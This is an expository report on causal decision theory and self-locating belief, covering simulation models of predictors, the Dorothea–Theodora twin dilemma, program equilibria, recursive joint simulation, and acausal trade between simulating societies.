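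In Newcomb's problem, let *p* be the agent's probability of taking one box. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses a predictor with accuracy *α* that reads the agent's policy and predicts one-boxing, and so fills the opaque box, with probability (2*α* − 1)*p* + (1 − *α*). This predictor behaves exactly like one that simulates the agent once with probability 2*α* − 1 and otherwise tosses a coin, although it runs no simulations. With $1 in the transparent box and a possible $10 in the opaque box, one-boxing is the best policy when *α* is above 0.55. A causal thirder who believes the predictor simulates in this way takes one box above the same threshold.

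The best policy depends on the slope of *F*, which is how fast the dependant's behaviour changes as yours does. If the transparent box holds *T* and the opaque box can hold *M*, a small increase in *p* costs you *T* times the increase and gains you *M* times the slope times the increase. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) concludes that you should always take one box if the slope is above *T*/*M* everywhere, and always take both if it is below *T*/*M* everywhere. Otherwise it may be best to randomise. Suppose the transparent box holds $500,000, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if *either* of two simulations takes one box. Then *F*(*p*) = 2*p* − *p*², and its slope, 2 − 2*p*, equals 1/2 at *p* = 3/4. The best policy is to take one box three-quarters of the time, which averages $1,062,500.

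### When an exact simulation model exists

Suppose a dependant runs *N* independent simulations of you, observes what they do, and then chooses by a rule that may involve chance. If *N* is 3, the probability that the simulations cooperate, cooperate and defect, in that order, is *p*²(1 − *p*). *F*(*p*), the probability that the dependant cooperates, is a sum of products like this one, each multiplied by the probability that the dependant cooperates after seeing that sequence. So *F*(*p*) is a polynomial in *p* and 1 − *p* with no negative coefficients. The same is true of 1 − *F*(*p*), the probability that the dependant defects.

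Cooper and colleagues prove the converse. Given two such polynomials, you can multiply any term of degree below *N* by *p* + (1 − *p*), which equals 1, until every term has degree *N*. If *N* = 3, for example, the coefficient of *p*²(1 − *p*) in *F*(*p*), divided by the three possible orders of two cooperations and one defection, gives the probability with which the dependant should cooperate after seeing that combination.

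A minus sign in the usual way of writing *F* is sometimes harmless, since 2*p* − *p*², for example, equals *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*). But no rewriting helps with *F*(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*), because the dependant would have to be certain to cooperate if you toss a fair coin and certain to defect if you always defect. If you always defect, all *N* simulations defect, so the dependant must respond to *N* defections by defecting. But if you toss a fair coin, all *N* simulations still defect with probability 1/2^*N*. The dependant then defects too, so it can't be certain to cooperate.

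With two acts, a polynomial *F* has an exact simulation model if *F*(*p*) stays strictly between 0 and 1 whenever *p* does, or if *F* is constant. So *F*(*p*) = 3.9*p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.975, has a model, but it needs at least 39 simulations. This dependant defects if it sees only defections or only cooperations, so both results must be very unlikely when you toss a coin for it to be nearly certain to cooperate.

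### Dorothea and Theodora

Cooper and colleagues illustrate their results with a variant of the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each can cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying against the other. Theodora faces the choice twice, and a drug prevents her from remembering the first time. If Theodora defects either time, Dorothea suffers as she would from an ordinary defection.

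| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

In the table, cooperating always lowers Dorothea's payoff by 2, and Theodora's cooperation always raises it by 3. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p* and Theodora cooperates with probability *F*(*p*) at each awakening, Dorothea's ex ante expected payoff is 2 − 2*p* + 3*F*(*p*)².

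Suppose Theodora is more indecisive than Dorothea. When Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates at each awakening with probability *F*(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³. Theodora therefore cooperates with probability 5/6 if Dorothea always cooperates, and with probability 1/6 if Dorothea always defects.

This function has an exact simulation model. At each awakening, Theodora runs three simulations of Dorothea and notes what the majority do. She does the same with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. Two awakenings with three simulations each make six simulated Dorotheas, and there is one real one. By thirding, Dorothea's credence in being simulated is therefore 6/7. (As before, the simulations have to want what is best for the real Dorothea.)

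If Dorothea is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two simulations in that awakening disagree, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Cooperating then raises the chance that Theodora cooperates at that awakening from 1/6 to 5/6, and this benefits Dorothea only if Theodora also cooperates at the other awakening. The expected gain from cooperating is therefore

6/7 × 3 × 2/3 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × *F*(*p*) − 1/7 × 2.

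A policy that mixes the two acts is ratifiable when this gain is zero, which happens at two values of *p*. Always defecting is also ratifiable, because if all the other simulations defect, one more vote to cooperate changes nothing.

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Theodora's chance at each awakening | Dorothea's expected payoff | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 2.08 | Yes |
| About 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
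| About 0.88 | 0.81 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.83 | 2.08 | No |

The best policy is to cooperate about 88 per cent of the time, and the worst is to cooperate about 36 per cent of the time. As with the absentminded driver, the policy Dorothea settles on depends on how often she expects to cooperate. She prefers to defect if she thinks she cooperates less than 36 per cent of the time, and to cooperate if she thinks the rate is somewhat higher. Always cooperating isn't ratifiable because, if the other simulations are sure to cooperate, one simulation can defect without changing the majority.

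### Approximating with more simulations

In another version, Dorothea takes medication that has a 20 per cent chance of confusing her and making her choose at random. If she would otherwise cooperate with probability *p*, she now cooperates with probability 0.8*p* + 0.1. She thinks Theodora has the same probability of cooperating at *both* awakenings, so *F*(*p*) = √(0.8*p* + 0.1) for each awakening. Dorothea's ex ante expected payoff is then 2.1 + 0.8*p*, so her best policy is to always cooperate, for an expected payoff of 2.9.

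A square root is not a polynomial, so no number of simulations reproduces this dependence exactly. But Theodora could run *N* simulations and put the fraction that cooperate into *F* in place of *p*. If three out of four simulations cooperate, she cooperates with probability √0.7, or about 0.84. As *N* grows, the fraction gets closer to *p*, so her probability of cooperating gets closer to *F*(*p*). Cooper and colleagues prove that this method can approximate any continuous dependence function arbitrarily closely, whatever the policy. They also prove that the best policies in the approximate problems converge to best policies in the original one.

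With *N* simulations at each awakening, Dorothea's credence that she is her real self is only 1/(2*N* + 1). Each simulation's influence on Theodora shrinks at about the same rate, so this low credence doesn't make Dorothea cooperate too readily. Her expected gain from cooperating is about 0.8/(2*N* + 1), so when *N* is large enough, always cooperating is her only ratifiable policy.

Approximation can make bad policies look ratifiable. Whether a policy is ratifiable depends on slopes, and two functions can have almost the same values but very different slopes. Adding tiny ripples to the approximation can create a flat spot at any policy, which makes that policy ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues show that in some problems *every* policy is the limit of ratifiable policies for some sequence of ever closer approximations. But every such sequence also has ratifiable policies that converge to the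 set of best policies. Cooper and colleagues think it likely that few other policies pass this stricter test of convergence under every sequence, but they don't prove it.

### Modelling small changes

A causal reasoner needs to know what would happen if it changed its present act, given the policy it expects to follow, but not what would happen under a completely different policy. So a simulation model can be good enough if it accurately predicts the effects of small departures from the expected policy.

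Suppose the medicated Dorothea expects always to cooperate. She can imagine that Theodora runs just one simulation at each awakening, and cooperates with probability 0.949 if the simulation cooperates and 0.527 if it defects. This model gives the correct value and slope of *F* at *p* = 1 but is badly wrong elsewhere. If Dorothea always defected, the model would put Theodora's probability of cooperating at 0.527, but the true probability is 0.316.

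There are now two simulations and one real Dorothea, so her credence in being simulated is 2/3. If she is a simulation, cooperating raises the chance that Theodora cooperates both times by 0.4, which is worth 1.2. If she is real, cooperating loses 1.6 on average, because one time in five the medication overrides her choice. The expected gain is 2/3 × 1.2 − 1/3 × 1.6, or about 0.27, so she is willing to cooperate.

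Cooper and colleagues prove that a local model of this kind exists exactly when *F* is differentiable at the expected policy, meaning it has a definite slope there. Even 4*p*(1 − *p*) has a local model for every *p*, although no single model works for all values of *p*. The best policy is always ratifiable under such a model.

The drawback is that the number of simulations, and what Theodora does with their output, may vary with Dorothea's policy. Cooper and colleagues describe this variation as evidential and not causal, meaning that Dorothea's policy is evidence about which simulations exist but doesn't bring them into existence. This is consistent, but it is a strange view for Dorothea to hold about her twin sister, who presumably runs no simulations.

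### Weighting dependants by their sensitivity

Cooper and colleagues' most general method, *generalised generalised thirding*, doesn't rely on simulations. It gives each dependant a weight, *ρ*, that measures how sensitive the dependant is to your policy. Your credence that you are choosing at a given place is proportional to the expected number of choices made there, multiplied by the weight of the dependant who makes them. For exact copies with a weight of 1, this is ordinary thirding. A dependant whose behaviour doesn't vary with your policy can have a weight of zero, in which case you needn't consider that you might be that dependant.

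The method also says what happens if you are in the dependant's place and choose an act *a*. The dependant doesn't simply do *a*, but follows a policy *τ*(*a*), which may mix several acts. The weight and *τ* have to match the slope of *F*. Writing *a* = 1 for cooperating and *a* = 0 for defecting, and moving your policy a small fraction *ε* of the way towards *a*, they must satisfy

*F*(*p* + *ε*(*a* − *p*)) ≈ *F*(*p*) + *ερ*(*τ*(*a*) − *F*(*p*)).

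So the dependant moves towards *τ*(*a*) at *ρ* times the rate at which you move towards *a*.

For the medicated Dorothea, Cooper and colleagues choose a weight of 0.8 for her own choice and 2 for each of Theodora's. Dorothea's credence in being herself is then 0.8/(0.8 + 2 + 2) = 1/6, and her credence in acting as Theodora is 5/6. If she is acting as Theodora, cooperating raises the chance that Theodora cooperates both times by 0.2. The expected gain from cooperating is 5/6 × 3 × 0.2 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6 for every *p*, so always cooperating is the only ratifiable policy.

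These credences are not the only ones that work. If you double Theodora's weight, you can halve the effect of each choice made in her place. The three methods give Dorothea quite different credences but lead her to the same choice:

| Method | Credence in being herself | Expected gain from cooperating | Gain × total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| *N* simulations at each awakening, with *N* large | 1/(2*N* + 1) | About 0.8/(2*N* + 1) | About 0.8 |
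| One simulation at each awakening, accurate near *p* = 1 | 1/3 | 4/15 | 0.8 |
| Weights of 0.8 and 2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0.8 |

The last column is the same because 0.8 is the slope of Dorothea's ex ante payoff, 2.1 + 0.8*p*. Cooper and colleagues prove that the gain and the total weight always multiply to give this slope, as in the theorem for exact copies. So whenever *F* is differentiable, every best policy is ratifiable under generalised generalised thirding, though worse policies may be ratifiable too. (Whether such adjustable weights deserve to be called beliefs is a separate question.)

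A weight need not correspond to a number of simulations either. If *F*(*p*) = 16*p*⁴/(1 + 16*p*⁴), a weight of 2 is enough, but the dependant changes so quickly around *p* = 1/2 that a model with a fixed number of simulations would need at least seven.

Under generalised generalised thirding, you also ignore what you can see. Suppose the twins in an ordinary twin Prisoner's Dilemma wear differently coloured shoes. A reasoner who considered only positions that fit its evidence could look down, work out which twin it was, and defect. Cooper and colleagues want their theory to support the best policy here too, so they don't require the positions to look alike. This departs greatly from the original simulation argument, in which you were unsure who you were because you couldn't tell from anything you saw.

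The theory may also count too many things as dependants, such as the fatal gene in Nozick's example. Suppose the man thinks that his chance of having the gene is 40 per cent if he plays baseball and 60 per cent if he becomes an academic. If he treats the gene as a dependant with *F*(*p*) = 0.4 + 0.2*p*, where *p* is the probability that he becomes an academic, he will choose baseball whenever a fifth of the harm from the disease outweighs his preference for academic life. A defender can borrow the evidential reasoner's reply that the man can already learn from his preferences anything he would learn from his choice, which makes *F* constant. But a causal reasoner who needs that reply has lost one of the main advantages of the causal theory.

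### Predictors that read probabilities

A predictor with access to your source code might calculate the exact probability of each of your acts instead of sampling them. Cooper and colleagues show that the best policy can become unstable if you might be the model inside such a predictor and you assume that the predictor will respond to your act as if you were certain to choose it.

They adapt a game from Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021). *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* describes situations in which causal reasoners voluntarily lose money. You can pay $1 to take box 1 or box 2, or take neither for free. The predictor predicts each act with a probability equal to the fourth power of your probability of choosing it, as if it ran four simulations of you and made a prediction only when all four agreed. If it predicts you will take a box, it puts $3 in the other one. If it predicts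 you will take neither, it puts $3 in a box chosen at random. If it makes no prediction, both boxes stay empty.

The best policy is to take a box about 4.6 per cent of the time, and to choose the same box in about 79 per cent of those cases. This earns about a cent on average. Suppose you follow this policy and favour box 1. If you are real, box 2 is slightly more likely to contain the money, so you would rather take box 2. If you are the predictor's model and the predictor treats your act as certain, taking box 2 makes it put $3 in box 1, which the real chooser favours. Either way you want to take box 2, so you abandon the best policy.

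The best policy is ratifiable if you instead suppose that you might be one of four simulations. The other three probably take neither box, so a simulation does the most good by also taking neither, because the predictor then puts $3 in one of the boxes. This offsets the real chooser's incentive to take a box. Generalised generalised thirding gives the same result, because it uses how the predictor's response would change if your probabilities changed slightly. It therefore also works for a predictor that reads your code, provided that the response varies smoothly with the probabilities.

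### Predictors that react to the slightest chance

A predictor that can read probabilities can also respond to a threshold. In Cooper and colleagues' example, a predictor gives you a bottle of wine, which it poisoned yesterday if it foresaw any chance that you would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to you, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. The probability that the wine is poisoned jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as your probability of drinking is above 0, so the best policy is never to drink.

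If you expect to follow this policy, the wine is safe. You would then gain 1 by drinking it if you are the real drinker. If you are in the predictor's place, your choice makes no difference, because the real drinker won't touch the wine whether or not it is poisoned. So drinking looks better overall, and the best policy isn't ratifiable.

Cooper and colleagues turn this into an impossibility theorem about theories of self-locating belief. They call a theory *faithful* if, whenever an exact copy of you has some chance of existing, you must have some credence in being that copy and must think that, if you are, choosing an act makes the copy more likely to do it. They call a theory *fanciful* if it sometimes gives you credence in being somewhere that has no chance of occurring under your policy. They prove that under any theory that is faithful and not fanciful, such as generalised generalised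 thirding, the best policy in the wine problem is not ratifiable. The result also covers theories on which your place in the world is evidence about later events, as in Lewis's version of halfing.

A fanciful theory could give the right answer if it had you assign more than a 1 in 101 chance to the wine in front of you being poisoned, since you would then leave it alone. But you would have to assign that chance while being certain that you never drink and that the predictor therefore never poisons the wine.

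The wine problem depends on a predictor that can detect any probability of drinking, however small. If the predictor ran 1,000 simulations and poisoned the wine if the agent drank in any of them, *F* would be smooth, and the best policy would be to drink with a probability of about 1 in 200,000. That policy is ratifiable for a causal thirder. Real predictors are more likely to resemble this one, since nobody can detect an arbitrarily small probability from a limited number of trials. But a predictor that reads source code could detect one if the code states it explicitly.

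Dropping both conditions on the theory doesn't help much. Cooper and colleagues consider a dependant that makes two choices and whose probability of choosing an act is yours rounded down to the nearest thousandth. It is almost an exact copy, but its dependence function is a step function. All the policies on one step lead to the same results, and they are best for a range of payoffs. For a policy that mixes two acts to be ratifiable across that range, you have to be indifferent between the acts throughout it. Your credences can't vary with the payoffs, so this is possible only if you think your act makes no difference to what the dependant does. You then have no reason to reject any mixed policy. A theory that always approved the best policy would approve every mixed policy in this problem, so its approval wouldn't distinguish the best policies from the other mixed ones.

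### Copies that share their random numbers

All the positive results also assume that dependants randomise independently of one another. Cooper and colleagues show why with a simpler version of the game with two boxes. The predictor runs one simulation of you and puts $3 in the box the simulation doesn't take. If the simulation takes neither, the predictor chooses the box at random.

If you and the simulation toss separate coins, the best policy is to pay $1 and choose a box at random. You find the $3 half the time, so you gain 50 cents on average. This policy is also the only ratifiable one for a causal thirder.

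Suppose that you and the simulation are programs that draw on the same random numbers, so you always do the same thing. Any box you take will be empty, and the best policy is to take neither. But if you expect to take neither, you think each box has a 50 per cent chance of holding $3. If you are real, paying $1 for one of them seems to gain you 50 cents on average. If you are the simulation, you are indifferent, because you expect the real chooser to take neither box. So you will pay if you have any credence in being real.

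Changing what you expect of your own behaviour doesn't help either. Whatever you think the simulation will do, at least one box seems to have an even chance or better of holding the $3. You buy that box, but the simulation has already chosen the same one, so you lose your dollar every time.

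## Trade between two agents who simulate each other

In most of the cases so far, one agent chooses and another forecasts the choice, but in a trade both agents choose and each wants to know what the other will do. Let A and B be the two distant societies from the earlier example, where A wants forests, B wants music, and each can give the other a benefit *b* at a loss *c* to itself.

Suppose B simulates A and helps if and only if the simulated A helps. If A gives credence *p* to being that simulation, helping gains *b* with probability *p* and loses *c* otherwise. A causal reasoner should therefore help if *p* is above *c*/(*b* + *c*). With *b* = 10 and *c* = 1, the threshold is about nine per cent, far above the tenth of a per cent needed with the prizes in Newcomb's problem. If *b* falls to 2, the threshold rises to a third.

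A also has to believe that B's help depends on what the simulation does. If B would help anyway, or would never help, A has nothing to gain by helping even if it is the simulation. A also needs goals that B can advance in B's own world, such as wanting forests to exist, no matter where. B can't help if A only wants to replant its own valley.

### Why B would keep its side

Once the simulation has finished, B knows what A does. Helping would lower B's payoff by *c* and could not change A's choice, so if B reasons causally and is sure it is real, it refuses. B has a causal reason to help only if it might be a simulation run by an A that is deciding whether to help. But then A's simulation of B has to include B's simulation of A, which has to include another simulation of B, and so on. This regress never ends if both agents always simulate before they choose, so neither makes a choice.

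Game theorists have studied this regress in *program games*, where each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then acts. The first solution, from the 1980s, was a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so a single extra space in one player's code prevents cooperation. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld 2018) proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability *ε*, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. It resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

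Two of these programs always cooperate with each other, because one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without running another simulation, and every program above it copies that choice. This takes (1 − *ε*)/*ε* simulations on average, which is 99 if *ε* is one per cent.

To see when the arrangement is stable, suppose B uses this program and A helps with probability *q*. B helps outright with probability *ε*, and otherwise copies a simulation that helps with probability *q*. A's expected payoff is

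*b*(*ε* + (1 − *ε*)*q*) − *cq* = *εb* + *q*((1 − *ε*)*b* − *c*).

A therefore can't do better than always helping if (1 − *ε*)*b* is at least *c*. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 1, *ε* can be as high as 0.9. For a game where *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, the limit is 2/3, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the same limit.

This result is about people who choose programs, and the programs need not be rational agents. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld said that programs that check for exact copies just follow their code. He thinks it is still unsettled how the programmer's point of view relates to that of an agent that knows others are simulating it.

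### The same condition from the inside

For this program, the two points of view lead to the same condition. The derivation and table below are original to this report.

Suppose A is a causal thirder and expects every other instance of A and B to follow Oesterheld's program. The real A may simulate a B, which may simulate another A, and so on. Likewise, the real B may simulate an A, which may simulate another B. The real agents are at depth 0, the agents they simulate are at depth 1, and so on. At each depth *d* there is at most one A, which exists with probability (1 − *ε*)^*d*. The expected number of As is 1/*ε*, so A's credence in being at depth *d* is *ε*(1 − *ε*)^*d*, and its credence in being real is only *ε*.

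Each agent that runs a simulation copies the result. An A at an odd depth therefore determines what the real B does, and an A at an even depth determines what the real A does. A's credence in being at an odd depth is (1 − *ε*)/(2 − *ε*), and its credence in being at an even depth is 1/(2 − *ε*). Helping gains *b* in the first case and costs *c* in the second, so the expected gain is

((1 − *ε*)*b* − *c*)/(2 − *ε*).

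This is positive exactly when (1 − *ε*)*b* is greater than *c*, as before. (A halfer gets a different condition, because the number of instances depends on chance.) With *b* = 10 and *c* = 1, the figures are:

| *ε* | Credence in being the real A | Credence in controlling A's act | Credence in controlling B's act | Expected gain from helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 50.3% | 49.7% | +4.47 |
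| 50% | 50% | 66.7% | 33.3% | +2.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0 |
| 95% | 95% | 95.2% | 4.8% | −0.48 |

When *ε* is small, A is almost certain that it is a simulation, but it still gives the loss from helping about half its full weight, because it may be part of the real A's own forecast of B. In that case, its choice makes the real A bear the loss.

A's reason to help depends on what it expects the others to do. If it expects them all to refuse whatever their simulations do, it can only lose *c* by helping, so always refusing is ratifiable too. What the programs do when they don't copy also matters. If both refused outright with probability *ε* and otherwise copied, they would always refuse.

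A further difficulty arises if A can reconsider after seeing its simulation of B. If the simulated B refuses, A should still help as long as it expects the agents above it to copy, because the expected gain from helping is unchanged. But if B knows that A will overlook a refusal, B has no reason to help. A fixed program avoids this problem because it copies automatically. Two reasoners who follow the same policy never see a refusal, so the policy is ratifiable, but neither would want to carry out the penalty meant to deter refusals.

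### Showing both agents every simulation

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies an arrangement that can solve this problem. Before two agents choose, a device shows them a simulation of their interaction. If the simulated agents don't have such a device, it doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because anyone who sees a simulation knows that they are real and defects. In the recursive version, the simulated agents have the device too. Each use of the device runs a further simulation with probability *p*, say 99 per cent, and otherwise the agents must choose immediately. The agents see what happened in every simulation nested below them, but can't tell whether they are simulated themselves. They care only about the payoffs of the real agents.

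Kovarik and colleagues prove that this is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly, with probability *p* of another round after each one. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round and the real choice to the last. Only the last round counts, but the players never know which round that is. Round *k* + 1 is the last with probability *p*^*k*(1 − *p*), which is also the weight it would have for a player who values each round at *p* times the one before.

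In repeated games, players can sustain cooperation with a *grim trigger*, cooperating until someone defects and defecting ever after. Here, A would help unless it saw a refusal in any simulation below it. If A refuses without having seen a refusal, there is a probability of 1 − *p* that it is real and saves *c*. If it is simulated, everyone above it refuses, and the real A gets nothing instead of *b* − *c*. Helping is at least as good if *p*(*b* − *c*) ≥ (1 − *p*)*c*, which simplifies to *pb* ≥ *c*. This is the same condition as for Oesterheld's program, with *p* in place of 1 − *ε*. With *b* = 10, *c* = 1 and *p* = 0.99, A's expected gain from refusing is 0.01 and its expected loss is 8.91.

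A would want to carry out this penalty, which is not true of copying. After a refusal, A expects everyone above it to refuse no matter what A does, so helping would achieve nothing.

A causal reasoner also doesn't have to choose between thirding and halfing here. In any course of events, at most one instance of A chooses after seeing exactly *k* simulations, so both rules give credence *p*^*n*(1 − *p*) to being *n* levels deep. (Lewis's version of halfing disagrees.)

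The equivalence holds for any number of players, but Oesterheld's program may never finish running when there are more than two. With three players, each instance has to simulate two others, and if *ε* is below 1/2 the simulations multiply faster than they stop. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving the programs a shared sequence of random numbers that makes all the simulations stop together. It also proves that without a shared sequence, programs that only simulate each other can't achieve everything that programs that compare code can. One reason is that two players who privately simulate a third may disagree about whether it defected, and so fail to punish it together. This is a problem for trade among many distant societies, which have no obvious way to agree on a sequence.

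### Agents that can tell they are real

Suppose everyone knows that the device never runs more than three nested simulations. An agent that sees three knows it is real, so it refuses to cooperate. An agent that sees two knows that it is either real or being watched by someone who will refuse anyway, so it refuses as well. By the same reasoning, agents that see one simulation or none also refuse. Cooperation can survive if the agents are uncertain about the limit, as real agents with finite computers might be.

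Agents might also detect a simulation by its flaws. Kovarik and colleagues describe an easy case in which Alice and Bob each write a program to decide how much to give to a charity. A third party, Cecile, runs the recursive simulation and donates what the top-level programs choose. The programs receive only a list of numbers, so they cannot tell whether they are real or simulated. If the programs had to make the donations from Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, Cecile would have to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems.

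Distant societies are a much harder case than banks. B would have to fake everything A might check, including A's night sky and the results of A's physics experiments. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 1, A refuses once it is more than about 91 per cent sure that its choice doesn't control B's.

B also has to keep simulating A until A's promised help is due, even if that is a thousand years away. If A knows that B stops earlier, then after that point A knows it is real, and if it reasons causally, it breaks the promise.

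### Simulators with opposite aims

Societies other than B may also simulate A. Suppose C hates B's music and will plant forests if its simulation of A *refuses* to play it. A can't tell whether it is real, in B's simulation, or in C's. If A helps B, it gains *b* in B's simulation, forgoes C's forests in C's simulation, and loses *c* in reality.

If B certainly exists, C exists with probability *r*, and both offer *b*, a thirder helps B when *b* − *rb* is greater than *c*. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 1, *r* has to be below 0.9, or below 0.45 if C offers 20. B can't persuade a thirder by running more simulations, because each one would control a smaller share of B's response. C has an advantage because it asks A only to do what A would prefer anyway.

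To decide, A needs to know the goals of the societies that might simulate it and how they would use its choice. An agent that is confident it is being simulated but knows nothing about its simulators' goals has no reason to help anyone in particular.

The purpose of a simulation can also be hard to recognise when there is only one other player. In the interview, Filan objected that Oesterheld's program cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, which it could safely exploit. Oesterheld replied that exploiting it may not be safe, because the other player might have chosen at random from a list of programs. The first program on the list always cooperates, and each later one cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the one before it. If you meet the first program, you may be in a simulation that a later program is running to test you. Oesterheld would take this possibility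 seriously if someone who knows the theory had written the opponent's program, but not if the opponent were a water bottle, because nobody is likely to be simulating how you treat one.

### Threats and unfair terms

B can make a credible threat by the same mechanism that makes its promises credible. B could simulate A and cut down forests worth *b* to A if the simulation refuses to help. A causal reasoner in A's position would make the same calculation as for a trade, because refusing loses *b* if A is the simulation and saves *c* if A is real. B might lose something and gain nothing by carrying out the threat, but it has a causal reason to do so if it might itself be a simulation that A is using to find out whether the threat is serious.

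Kovarik and colleagues point out that a grim trigger can also enforce unfair terms. For example, B might refuse to help whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten, but demand that A help even then. With *b* = 10, *c* = 1 and *p* = 0.99, A would get about 8 on average and B about 9.1, instead of the 9 each would get if both always helped. If *p* is close enough to 1, B can refuse to help in almost nine cases out of ten and demand that A always help, since A still does better than if nobody helped.

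Repeated games have very many equilibria, and recursive simulation has all of them too. Some leave everyone worse off than they would be without simulation. Kovarik and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice, because people would have to agree to use simulation and would agree only if they expected to gain. Distant societies lack this protection, because B can simulate A without anyone's permission.

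If A cares only about the real world, it doesn't mind what happens to it in a simulation, so it can ignore the sort of threat that makes Elga's Dr. Evil surrender.

### Whether this is acausal trade

A causal reasoner's reasons to cooperate here involve only ordinary cause and effect. The simulated A runs on B's computer, and its choice causes B to plant trees. One could therefore call this an ordinary trade between a simulation and whoever runs it.

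But the simulated A gives B nothing that B wants, because its music is only simulated. B benefits from the real A's music, which B can't influence, and the real A's playing doesn't cause B to plant anything. The real societies benefit each other without interacting, so this counts as acausal trade as defined earlier. Unlike the evidential reasoner, each agent helps because it might be the simulation that decides what the other side does.

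If B wanted something that the simulated A could supply, such as new compositions, and gave it something in return, the exchange would be ordinary trade. The simulated A would then have a reason to cooperate even if it knew it was in a simulation.

### Whether the agents need to simulate each other

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) showed that programs can also cooperate by proving things about each other. One such program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. Two copies of this program cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. The reason is Löb's theorem, which holds that if a system of arithmetic can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can prove *P*. Let *P* be the claim that both programs cooperate. If *P* is provable, each program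 will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperate itself. The system can prove this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove *P*.

Critch later showed that this still works for programs that only search for proofs up to some maximum length, if that maximum is large enough. Oesterheld showed that such proof-based programs also cooperate with his program that simulates the other agent.

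Some people who take acausal trade seriously reject nested simulation as a way to think about it. Simulating a society that is itself simulating another takes an enormous amount of computing, whereas a proof about a proof can be short. They also doubt that trading with one partner at a time is efficient. A society could instead work out what other societies tend to value and provide that, so that many reward it at once. Or it could follow norms that most societies would endorse on reflection, such as not entering another's territory without consent.

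It may be impossible to prove anything useful about a system as opaque as a large neural network, but one can still run it and see what it does. Nobody has shown that the proof-based results about small programs extend to whole societies. Simulations may also need less computation than they seem to. When the simulated A tries to simulate B, the real B could stop the nested simulation and give the simulated A a ready-made result, provided that the simulated A can't tell the difference.

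If A is a causal reasoner, it can't suspect that it is a proof. So if B only reasons about A's code, A refuses to help, and B can't prove that A helps. B therefore has a reason to simulate causal reasoners it wants to trade with, even when predicting their behavior with proofs would take less computation.

### Whether simulations of us would serve trade

Some people suggest that if we are living in a simulation, someone is using it for acausal trade. Traders would want to know which groups will control a civilisation's resources, what those groups value, and whether they are willing to trade. The period just before a civilisation can make binding long-term deals would be especially informative, and we may be living in that period.

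Others reply that our simulators might be historians, or might be running us for entertainment. Proponents answer that these simulators could sell what they learn to traders. But people never sell much of the information they produce that would be useful to someone else, and a simulation run late in the universe's history might come after all the trades were settled. Sceptics add that no decision theory is well enough established to make anyone confident that acausal trade happens. Proponents think it requires only that some powerful agents accept a decision theory that permits it. They also think that even causal reasoners can trade through simulations.

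Another objection is that there may be too many civilisations to simulate them all. Traders would have to sample a few and base their policy on the average, which would let a civilisation benefit without contributing. One reply is that if every civilisation simulates a million others, each will be simulated a million times on average. Traders could then help a civilisation they simulate only if it helps the civilisations that it simulates.

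This reply works for a causal reasoner only if each civilisation's reward depends on what its own simulations do. If traders reward everyone according to how simulations behave on average, one simulation's refusal barely reduces its own civilisation's reward. Similarly, if we are in a simulation run for entertainment, we have this kind of reason to help a distant society only if the results reach someone who will act on them.

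## Partners who never simulate you

The simulation argument depends on someone running a model of you, which many possible partners never do. A twin may choose as you do because you think alike. A distant civilisation may have worked out how agents in general tend to reason without ever considering you. In both cases, there is no simulation of you whose choice could affect the partner's, so a causal reasoner who knows this refuses to cooperate, however closely the two choices match.

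### Twins with different hats

Suppose someone copies you perfectly, gives you a blue hat and your copy a red one, and puts you in separate rooms. As before, each of you can send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000. You know that the original got the blue hat.

Indexically selfish twins had no causal reason to send the money even when they couldn't tell who was who. Twins who cared only about the original's money did have one, but the hats remove it. You can see that you are the original, so you keep the $1,000. (If you didn't know who got which hat, the colour would tell you nothing and you would still send the money.)

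An evidential reasoner ignores the hats unless it thinks their colour affects how people choose. It sends the money if doing so raises the twin's probability of doing the same by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

Evidential reasoners can also lose their reason to cooperate, but they would have to learn their partner's choice. Oesterheld's 2017 paper *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* illustrates this with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each decide by post whether to give every other player $2 or take $5 for themselves. If they all give, they get $38 each, and if they all take, they get $5 each. An evidential reasoner gives if doing so raises every other player's chance of giving by more than about 13 percentage points.

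In one version, a postal worker with an almost perfect record of predicting the replies tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will take the $5. The player's own choice now gives hardly any evidence about theirs, so an evidential reasoner takes the $5. The postal worker tells all the players his predictions, which is why so many of them take it.

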